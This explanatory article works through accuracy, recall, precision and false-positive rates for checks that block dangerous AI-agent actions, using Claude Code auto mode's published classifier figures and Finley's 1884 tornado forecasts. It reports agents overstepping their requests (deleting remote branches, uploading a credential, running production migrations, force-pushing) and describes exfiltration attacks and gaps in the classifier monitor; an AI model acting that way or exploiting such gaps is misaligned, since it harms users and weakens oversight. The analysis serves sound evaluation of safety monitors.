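# Error rates for detecting rare dangerous actions: accuracy, precision, recall and relative reduction in false positives

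## The four outcomes of a safety check

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and sending data to other machines. Most of these actions are routine, but a few destroy something the user needed or expose something the user wanted to keep private, and the agent often works with nobody watching. Developers therefore add a check that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs. The check may be a fixed rule, a second model that reads the proposed command, or a person who clicks "approve".

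Every safety check sometimes blocks a harmless action and sometimes lets a dangerous one through. Medicine and statistics have long had measures for these errors, such as accuracy, recall, precision and the false-positive rate, and developers of AI agents now publish them too. Each measure is a simple fraction calculated from the same four counts. When dangerous actions are rare, a check can score very well on one measure and badly on another, so a reader who sees only the good score will misjudge the check.

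### What a check has to catch

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents did something nobody had asked for. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about its coding agent Claude Code, describes several. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

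In another incident, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In a third, it tried to run migrations, which change how a database stores its data, on a production database, one that a live service depends on. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

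A command's wording is often not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Deleting a remote branch, for example, is routine if the user asked for that specific branch to be deleted. A check has to compare the action with the request, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases. So before anyone can count a check's errors, someone has to decide whether each test action should be blocked or allowed. That decision is the action's reference label. From here on, a dangerous action is one labeled "block", and a harmless action is one labeled "allow".

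### The two-by-two table

Two possible labels and two possible decisions make four outcomes.

| | Dangerous action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocks** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Check allows** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" here means "blocked as dangerous". The word is used as it is in medicine, where a positive test is usually bad news for the patient. "True" and "false" indicate whether the decision agrees with the reference label.

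If the check blocks the deletion of the remote branches, that is a true positive. If it allows the deletion, that is a false negative, and the team loses its branches. Suppose the agent instead wants to do something harmless, such as install a software package that the project's files already list as required. Allowing the installation is a true negative. Blocking it is a false positive, and the agent has to find another way or give up.

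The columns of the table are usually very unequal. The base rate, written *p*, is the share of all checked actions that are dangerous. It describes the actions being checked, not the quality of the check, so the same check can face different base rates in a team that uses its agent to tidy documentation and a team that lets its agent work on live servers. The base rate also depends on where the check sits. If a simple rule approves the safest actions beforehand, the base rate among the remaining actions rises, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

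With *N* for the number of all checked actions (TP + FP + TN + FN), the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Share it gives | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | dangerous actions among all checked actions | (TP + FN) / *N* |
| Accuracy | correct decisions among all decisions | (TP + TN) / *N* |
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate) | blocked actions among dangerous ones | TP / (TP + FN) |
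| False-negative rate (FNR) | allowed actions among dangerous ones | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall |
| Specificity | allowed actions among harmless ones | TN / (TN + FP) |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | blocked actions among harmless ones | FP / (TN + FP) = 1 − specificity |
| Precision | dangerous actions among blocked ones | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Absolute reduction in false positives | fall in the FPR, in percentage points | old FPR − new FPR |
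| Relative reduction in false positives | fall in the FPR as a share of the old rate | (old FPR − new FPR) / old FPR |

### A working check: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic, and people who approve that often tend to stop reading what they approve. Auto mode, launched in March 2026, lets a model decide. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, said the check might make both kinds of error, still allowing some risky actions and occasionally blocking benign ones.

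Most actions never reach the model. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, run immediately. So do actions the user has already allowed through a narrow rule, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode drops very broad rules, such as blanket permission for all shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check. File edits inside the project directory also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control. The model checks the remaining actions, which are mostly shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, file operations outside the project and launches of further agents.

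These remaining actions go to what Anthropic calls the transcript classifier, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) instructed to decide which actions to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands themselves. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, where an attacker could have planted instructions.

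The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is prompted to "err on the side of blocking". If the filter allows the action, it runs. If the filter flags the action, a second stage takes the same input with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning before the verdict. Auto mode blocks the action only if the second stage also flags it. The agent is then told that the action was off limits and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode asks a human to decide.

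The check is split into two stages because reasoning takes time and computing power. With a filter in front, Anthropic uses reasoning only on the actions the filter flags. The second stage never receives the actions the filter allowed, so it can't catch a danger the filter missed. It can only allow actions the filter flagged. Adding it can therefore lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate, but it can't raise the first or lower the second.

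That is the pattern in the rates that Anthropic published at launch.

| | FPR on 10,000 real tool calls | FNR on 52 real overeager actions | FNR on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline (both stages) | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 tool calls came from Anthropic employees' everyday work. The 52 overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. This set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous during real work and someone has to capture and label the attempt. With so few cases, the true rate could differ considerably from 17%. Anthropic generated the 1,000 exfiltration attempts, which try to send private data somewhere it does not belong, for the test. They include credentials hidden in web addresses and code pushed to untrusted servers,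 and many are disguised.

Nine misses out of 52 make 17%, but no whole number of misses makes the table's figure of 6.6%. Three would make 5.8% and four would make 7.7%. An average over repeated runs could produce 6.6%, but Anthropic does not explain the figure.

These figures are from the launch. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the default classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper that compares approval systems for coding agents, still describes auto mode in a later version of Claude Code as built-in rules plus a two-stage transcript classifier.

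Newer error rates exist only for dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The post also reports tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. Auto mode missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened the classifier and 7% afterwards.

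The 89% is not evidence of an improvement on the 83% recall at launch, because a command chosen for being clearly dangerous is probably easier to catch than an overeager one that looks like sensible problem-solving. Anthropic also warns against taking the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. More importantly, both tests used only dangerous actions, so they give true positives and false negatives but cannot give a false-positive rate. The launch figures are old, but they appear to be the latest that cover both kinds of error.

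### 100,000 actions

To make the rates easier to picture, this example converts them to counts for 100,000 checked actions, assuming that 100 are dangerous (a base rate of 0.1%) and 99,900 are harmless. It applies the false-negative rates from the 52 real cases to the dangerous actions and the false-positive rates from real traffic to the harmless ones.

The full pipeline allows 17% of the 100 dangerous actions, which makes 17 false negatives and 83 true positives. It blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which makes about 400 false positives and 99,500 true negatives. The middle column shows the same calculations for the filter alone.

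| Outcome | Filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (dangerous, blocked) | about 93 | 83 |
| False negatives (dangerous, allowed) | about 7 | 17 |
| False positives (harmless, blocked) | about 8,490 | about 400 |
| True negatives (harmless, allowed) | about 91,410 | about 99,500 |

The second stage accounts for the difference between the columns. It releases about 8,090 harmless actions that the filter would have blocked, which cuts false positives by about 95%, but it also releases about 10 dangerous ones.

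These counts use published error rates, but the 0.1% base rate is an assumption because Anthropic didn't give one. It can't be inferred from Anthropic's figures on how users respond to permission requests. Anthropic reports that users were approving 97% of requests by August, but the other 3% were not necessarily dangerous. People reject harmless actions because they have changed their minds or want the job done differently, and the experiment with the paid testers suggests that they approve most dangerous ones.

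The assumed number of dangerous actions affects some counts more than others. If 200 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous instead of 100, the full pipeline would let 34 of them through instead of 17, but it would still block about 400 harmless actions.

The example also applies two rates from different test sets to a single stream of actions. It counts all 10,000 tool calls as reaching the classifier, though Anthropic does not say whether they include file reads and other actions that would normally skip it. If the example used the rate from the synthetic exfiltration attempts instead of the 52 real cases, about 6 dangerous actions would get through the full pipeline rather than 17. The real cases are the better choice despite their small number, because an agent actually attempted these actions in somebody's working session. Anthropic agrees and calls the 17% "the honest number".

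## Accuracy and the check that never blocks

Most people look at accuracy first. In the running example, the full pipeline makes about 99,583 correct decisions out of 100,000 (83 true positives and about 99,500 true negatives), so its accuracy is 99.58%. The fast filter alone has an accuracy of 91.50%.

A check that never blocks anything is wrong about the 100 dangerous actions and right about the 99,900 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 99.90%. That is the highest of the three, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick this check.

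Critics pointed out this trap in the 1880s, yet accuracy is still popular. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) cites a survey of 517 papers on data in which one class is much rarer than the other, and 201 used accuracy. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, where more than half of the papers used it. Researchers who build checks for AI agents use it too, sometimes alongside other measures. *ToolSafe* (2026) scores such checks by accuracy, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall.

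### Why accuracy is almost all specificity

Out of *N* checked actions, *pN* are dangerous, and the check blocks a share of them equal to its recall. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and the check allows a share of them equal to its specificity. Adding up these correct decisions and dividing by *N* gives

accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × specificity

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of recall and specificity, and the base rate sets the weights. At the assumed base rate of 0.1%, specificity has 999 times the weight of recall. For the full pipeline the sum is

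0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.996 = 0.00083 + 0.99500 = 0.99583

Recall contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point to accuracy. If Anthropic improved the pipeline to catch every dangerous action, with the same false-positive rate, accuracy would rise from 99.58% to 99.60%. If the pipeline broke and caught none of them, accuracy would fall to 99.50%. Someone watching only accuracy could easily mistake either change for noise. Halving the false-positive rate would raise accuracy to 99.78%, about twelve times the gain from catching every dangerous action.

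Very different checks can also have the same accuracy. The full pipeline makes about 417 errors by allowing 17 dangerous actions and blocking 400 harmless ones. A check that allowed all 100 dangerous actions and blocked 317 harmless ones would make the same number of errors, so both would have an accuracy of 99.58%.

Some real reviewers come close to never blocking. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more permission requests. Suppose a tired reviewer stops 5 of the 100 dangerous actions in the running example and never refuses a harmless one. (This is generous, since real users sometimes refuse harmless requests.) The reviewer makes 99,905 correct decisions, over 300 more than the full pipeline, but lets 95 dangerous actions through.

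### What it takes to beat "never block"

A check and the never-block rule agree about every action the check allows, so any difference in accuracy comes from the actions the check blocks. When the check blocks a dangerous action, it is right and the never-block rule is wrong. When it blocks a harmless action, the never-block rule is right. The difference in accuracy is therefore

accuracy of the check − accuracy of never blocking = (TP − FP) / *N*

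A check is more accurate than one that never blocks only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%. The full pipeline has 83 true positives and about 400 false positives, so it makes about 317 more errors than a check that never blocks, and its accuracy is about 0.32 percentage points lower.

The same condition can take the form of a minimum base rate. True positives outnumber false positives when *p* × recall is greater than (1 − *p*) × FPR, and solving for *p* gives

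*p* > FPR / (recall + FPR)

The full pipeline is as accurate as a check that never blocks when the base rate of dangerous actions is 0.004 / 0.834, or about 0.48%. At that rate, 480 of the 100,000 actions would be dangerous instead of the assumed 100, and the pipeline would block about 398 dangerous actions and about 398 harmless ones. The filter alone has a much higher false-positive rate, so it would need a base rate of about 8.3% to match that check.

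Better recall would hardly help the pipeline become more accurate than a check that never blocks. Even if it caught every dangerous action but still blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, it would be more accurate only at base rates above about 0.40%. At a base rate of 0.1% and with its present recall, the pipeline would need a false-positive rate below about 0.083%, roughly a fifth of the published figure.

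Rare classes cause the same problem in other fields. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett use the same ratio as their running example, 999 ordinary cases to one unusual one, and note that it may be hard for a learning algorithm to beat the 99.9% accuracy of always choosing the common class. They say that ratios of about 100 to 1 are common in fraud detection and that ratios above a million to one have been reported in other applications.

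Relying on accuracy can cause problems in training as well as testing, because a model trained to maximise accuracy on data with very few dangerous actions may learn to allow everything. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes how judging classifiers by accuracy favours the common class, sometimes so heavily that the resulting classifier never predicts the rare one.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

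The best-known case of the never-block problem comes from weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps experimented with predicting tornadoes. Twice a day he used weather maps to judge whether conditions over the next several hours were favourable for a tornado in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He published the results that July. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute that followed, pools them into one table.

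| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast no tornado** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley calculated the percentage of forecasts that came true, which is accuracy. For the whole table it is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, says Finley claimed accuracies of about this level. According to Murphy, however, Finley printed the percentages but made no claims about the results in his text.

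Readers objected within weeks. In August, a letter in *Science* signed only "G" pointed out that most of Finley's successes were forecasts of no tornado. The writer observed that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right at least 95% of the time. Grove Karl Gilbert published a fuller criticism in September. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that he was also "G" but found no proof.

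Gilbert calculated that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, an accuracy of 98.2%. Finley was right on 44 fewer occasions because he had 72 false alarms and only 28 hits.

Finley's forecasts were still useful. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, fewer than two would have coincided with a tornado, but 28 actually did. Gilbert saw "encouraging progress" in the work. He objected to the scoring because it treated forecasts of a tornado and of no tornado as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were rare.

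Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct forecasts of no tornado altogether. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both:

TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 22.8%

He was not fully satisfied with it, because an equally skilled forecaster would score higher where tornadoes were more common. He subtracted the number of hits expected by chance, about 1.8, from the top and bottom of the fraction, which lowered Finley's score to 21.6%. Meteorologists have since reinvented the simpler ratio at least twice and now call it the threat score or the critical success index.

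The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published another solution in November. He imagined two witnesses sharing the forecasts. An infallible witness makes a share *i* of them and is always right. An ignorant witness makes the rest by guessing, and forecasts a tornado a share *j* of the time whatever the weather. Together they would catch a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* of the tornadoes, which is their recall. They would raise a false alarm on a share (1 − *i*)*j* of the occasions without a tornado, which is their false-positive rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the recall leaves *i*, which Peirce took as the measure of the forecaster's knowledge:

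*i* = recall − FPR = 54.9% − 2.6% = 52.3%

Beh notes that W. J. Youden arrived at the same formula for medical tests in 1950. Many people now call it Youden's J.

Both scores give zero to anyone who never forecasts a tornado. The table below also applies them to the running example, with its assumed base rate of 0.1%.

| | Accuracy | Gilbert's ratio of verification | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
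| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 22.8% | 52.3% |
| Never forecast a tornado | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Full pipeline | 99.58% | 16.6% | 82.6% |
| Filter alone | 91.50% | 1.1% | 84.9% |
| Never block | 99.90% | 0% | 0% |

The never-block check is worthless by both Gilbert's ratio and Peirce's score, but the two measures rank the full pipeline and the filter differently. Gilbert's ratio puts the full pipeline far ahead, because its denominator includes the filter's 8,490 false positives. Peirce's score puts the filter slightly ahead. His formula gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false-positive rate, although in the running example a point of recall is one dangerous action and a point of the false-positive rate is 999 harmless ones.

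The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed his own score but later decided that correcting Finley's percentage for chance would not fix it. In an 1888 paper that Murphy summarises, he argued that the mistake was to average the success rates of two different kinds of prediction. Finley was right in 28% of his tornado forecasts and 99% of his forecasts of no tornado. The 96.6% is the average of those two rates, weighted by the number of forecasts of each kind, and 2,703 of the 2,803 forecasts were for no tornado.

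### The same check on a different test set

The base rate sets the weights in the accuracy formula, so accuracy changes whenever the mix of test actions changes, even if the check stays the same. The next table varies the base rate and keeps the published recall and specificity fixed.

| Base rate (assumed) | Never block | Filter alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 99.6% |
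| 1% | 99.0% | 91.5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 91.3% |

On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, the never-block check is only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. But the filter is now more accurate than the full pipeline. With 50,000 actions of each kind, the full pipeline would miss 8,500 dangerous actions and block 200 harmless ones, making 8,700 errors. The filter would miss 3,300 and block 4,250, making 7,550 errors. The filter is the more accurate of the two whenever dangerous actions make up more than about 44% of the test set.

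In real use, the filter would block about 21 times as many harmless actions as the full pipeline, so its 92.5% accuracy on a balanced test would mislead a developer who chose it on that basis. The filter's accuracy barely changes in the table because its recall (93.4%) and specificity (91.5%) are close together, so changing their weights makes little difference. The full pipeline's accuracy drops by more than eight points because its recall is much lower than its specificity.

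*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which discusses the same problem for medical classifiers, presents a balanced test set as the simplest way to avoid favouring the common class. It also recommends evaluating at other class mixes when users need to know how a classifier will perform under their own conditions. If a check has a fixed threshold, anyone who knows its recall and specificity can do this without a new test by putting their own base rate into the accuracy formula.

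The calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay the same from one set of actions to another, and often they don't. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for checks on agents that operate computers, includes results for DeAction, a check running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeAction has a reported accuracy of 84% on an earlier benchmark, MisActBench, but the same setup reached only 58% on OSGuard. The two benchmarks contain different actions and a different mix of safe and unsafe actions. The mix alone can't explain the lower accuracy, because DeAction was also worse at recognising unsafe actions, where the drop was biggest.

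### When accuracy is the right measure

The arithmetic behind the never-block result is correct, though the result looks absurd. In the running example, the full pipeline makes about 417 errors and the never-block check makes 100. If every error did equal harm and one action in a thousand were dangerous, a team would be better off without the pipeline.

Accuracy is a defensible measure when the mix of cases in the test matches real use and both kinds of error do equal harm, because the most accurate check then does the least total harm. Flores and colleagues set out the proof. They also require that the people affected agree on the trade-off, and they think real decisions rarely meet these conditions.

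Checks on AI agents meet neither the condition about the mix of actions nor the one about the harm from each kind of error. Without a published base rate, a developer can't copy the real mix into a test set. A random sample of real actions would have the right mix for the team it came from, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 10 dangerous actions, too few to measure recall well. Pooling the test sets that Anthropic used wouldn't help either, because their sizes reflect only how many examples the company collected, so the accuracy figure would describe a mix that nobody has observed.

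One kind of error is also much more harmful than the other. Anthropic says that when auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually loses only one attempt, but a dangerous action that gets through may be impossible to undo. Provost and Fawcett give the example of mushrooms, where calling a poisonous one edible is far worse than throwing away a good one. In the running example, the full pipeline stops 83 dangerous actions and blocks about 400 harmless ones. It therefore does less harm than never blocking if missing a dangerous action is more than about five times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

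## Recall and the false-negative rate: how much danger gets through

Recall is calculated only from the dangerous actions, so the 99,900 harmless ones that largely determine accuracy don't affect it. In the running example, the full pipeline has a recall of 83%, while the check that never blocks has a recall of zero.

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through, here 17%. It equals 100% minus recall, but the two rates can leave different impressions. For example, raising recall from 83% to 91.5% would halve the number of dangerous actions that get through, though the increase sounds modest.

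Both rates are conditional on the action being dangerous, so a 17% false-negative rate means that the pipeline allows 17% of dangerous actions. This is easy to confuse with the share of allowed actions that are dangerous, which is much lower. In the running example, the pipeline allows about 99,517 actions, and 17 of them, or about 0.02%, are dangerous.

A check can easily achieve perfect recall by blocking everything. It would catch all 100 dangerous actions, but it would also block all 99,900 harmless ones, and the agent could hardly work. Less extreme checks can also raise recall by blocking more actions, as the fast filter does. A developer who chose by recall alone would rank blocking everything first, the filter second and the pipeline last.

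### Which dangerous actions count

By definition, recall does not depend on the base rate. If dangerous actions become ten times as common and the check performs equally well on the new ones, it blocks ten times as many and misses ten times as many, so recall stays the same. A developer can therefore measure recall on a test set made up entirely of dangerous actions and apply the result where such actions are rare.

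This works only if the dangerous actions in the test resemble those in real use. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* finds that the usual medical definition of sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, doesn't specify which population those people come from. The choice of population can change the measured sensitivity.

Doctors call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases come in degrees and that tests are most likely to misjudge people near the borderline. A pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy. In another hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% among infected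 hospital patients and 72% among infected people in the general population, so the share of infections that the same test misses rises from 3% to 28%.

Dangerous agent actions also range from obvious to borderline. Sending a password to an unknown server is clearly dangerous, but deleting a remote branch after a request to "clean up old branches" might be what the user wanted. Auto mode's published false-negative rates vary with the kind of action tested. At launch, Anthropic measured 5.7% on synthetic exfiltration attempts and 17% on real overeager actions, while Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports 81% in an outside test on ambiguous tasks. A recall figure should therefore come with a description of the dangerous actions used to measure it.

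### From a rate to a number of misses

A team that uses a check will also want to know how many dangerous actions to expect on its own systems. The expected number of misses is

expected misses = *N* × *p* × FNR

In the running example, the full pipeline would miss 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.17 = 17 dangerous actions. The next table uses the same published false-negative rates with different assumed base rates.

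| Base rate (assumed) | Dangerous actions in 100,000 | Missed by the filter alone | Missed by the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 66 | 170 |

The filter has better recall than the full pipeline, but at a base rate of 1% it misses almost four times as many dangerous actions as the pipeline does at 0.1%. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, similarly concludes that the number of cases a test misses depends on how common the disease is, whatever the test's sensitivity.

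The number of misses also depends on how many actions agents take. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly because it lets agents work for longer without interruption. If a team halves its false-negative rate but its agents then take twice as many actions, with the same base rate, it should expect as many misses as before.

An expected number is an average, and a team may care more about the chance of any miss at all. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and each has a 17% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that the check blocks all ten is 0.83 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.16. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

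1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%

Auto mode's misses are probably not independent, however, because many of them have the same cause. Anthropic examined them and found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. The user's request stays in the transcript, so if the agent tries another force-push later in the session, the classifier may well make the same mistake.

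In the extreme case, the ten actions are so alike that the check either blocks them all or allows them all. The chance of at least one miss is then only 17%, but a miss means that all ten actions get through. The expected number of misses is 1.7, the same as if the misses were independent. If misses tend to occur together, fewer than 84% of sessions with ten dangerous actions will include a miss, but those that do will have more misses on average.

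### People and auto mode on the same 1,053 commands

Whether a false-negative rate of 17% is alarming depends on what would have happened without the check. The natural comparison is human recall, which Anthropic measured in its August 2026 experiment with paid testers.

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. The planted command appeared partway through each session. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands.

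The testers' recall was 13.6% and auto mode's was 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the paired table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
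| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Going by the table, if either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, raising recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, instead of 6. Some of the planted commands may have looked less dangerous than others to both people and the classifier.

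While the testers' recall fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, auto mode's stayed flat however long the session was. (This 17% is a recall and has nothing to do with the pipeline's false-negative rate of 17%.)

Anthropic suspects that approving requests becomes a habit. Another possible reason is psychologists' finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a luggage scan. Each compared trials in which about half the images contained a target with trials in which far fewer did. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items showed no reliable change.

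Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half the cases they saw had cancer. The service's specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their normal work than these six did.

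The base rate isn't part of the formula for recall, but it can still affect a human reviewer's recall by changing how the reviewer decides. How strongly this applies to permission requests is uncertain. The effect that Caruso and colleagues measured was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and someone approving an agent's commands rarely gets that feedback. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effect of dangerous commands being rare from the effects of tiredness or habit.

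### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment measures only recall, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%. Evans and colleagues included 50 cancer-free cases, so they could also count false alarms. Anthropic published no comparable figure for harmless commands, so its results don't show whether auto mode or the testers blocked harmless work more often.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because nothing of their own was at risk, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 results would include many near-identical decisions, making them weaker evidence about auto mode than results from 1,053 different commands.

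Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. An outside vendor ran the sessions, but an independent replication would make the comparison more convincing. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog the next day that he readily believed auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

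Even so, careless testing conditions could explain the whole gap in recall only if people blocked more than six times as large a share of dangerous commands in their own work as they did in the study.

### What an average recall can hide

A single recall figure is an average over all the dangerous actions in a test, so the most numerous kind has the most influence. In Anthropic's two launch test sets, the full pipeline missed 9 of the 52 real overeager actions (17%) and 57 of the 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts (5.7%). Pooling the two sets would give 66 misses out of 1,052, a false-negative rate of about 6%, and would hide the much higher rate for the real actions. Anthropic avoided this by publishing the two rates separately.

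Some categories have low recall because the check has too little information. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. Depending on a file in the project, it may delete only temporary files or it may delete the source code and its history. A check that reads only the command can't determine which will happen.

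The researchers tested six existing approval systems, including auto mode, on two sets of tasks. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks covering many kinds of harm, between 14.8% and 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. The other set had 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a script or program that deleted or overwrote a protected file, and between 35.3% and 94.1% of them ended in harm.

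These percentages count tasks that ended in harm, not individual actions that a check allowed, so they aren't false-negative rates. The researchers also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. They were promoting a rival system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and judges its effects. But an attack that Willison describes also makes the weakness plausible. In it, a malicious software package tells the agent to download "model files" with a second package, which then steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

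A classifier can also improve overall and still miss attacks it used to catch. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks by Apollo Research, the new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall recall improved, but a team exposed mainly to attacks in that 2% would have been safer with the old version.

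Recall also counts every miss equally, however much harm the missed action does. Suppose that 90 of the 100 dangerous actions in the running example would do minor damage and 10 would destroy a live database. A check that caught 83 of the minor actions and none of the destructive ones would have a recall of 83%. A check that caught 73 of the minor actions and all 10 destructive ones would have the same recall, but almost any team would prefer the second check.

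Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 by having a model grade the severity of harm in sessions its safety systems had flagged. The scale ran from 0, for something fully reversible such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

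Those figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the recall for severe actions. The people who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work from those who approved each action themselves. But a team could use the same scale to divide a test set by severity and report recall for each level. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a similar practice in medicine, where reporting guidelines call for researchers to describe how severe the disease was among the people they tested. For a check on an agent, a team would learn much more from separate recall figures for reversible and irreversible actions than from the average.

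## Specificity and the false-positive rate: how often harmless actions are blocked

A check that blocks everything makes errors only on harmless actions. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks, is 100%, compared with 8.5% for the fast filter and 0.4% for the full pipeline. Specificity, the share of harmless actions that a check allows, is 0%, 91.5% and 99.6% respectively.

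Specificities near 100% are easy to misread. In the running example, the filter's specificity is 91.5% and the pipeline's is 99.6%, but the filter blocks about 8,490 harmless actions and the pipeline about 400. The difference is easier to see in their false-positive rates, which are 8.5% and 0.4%.

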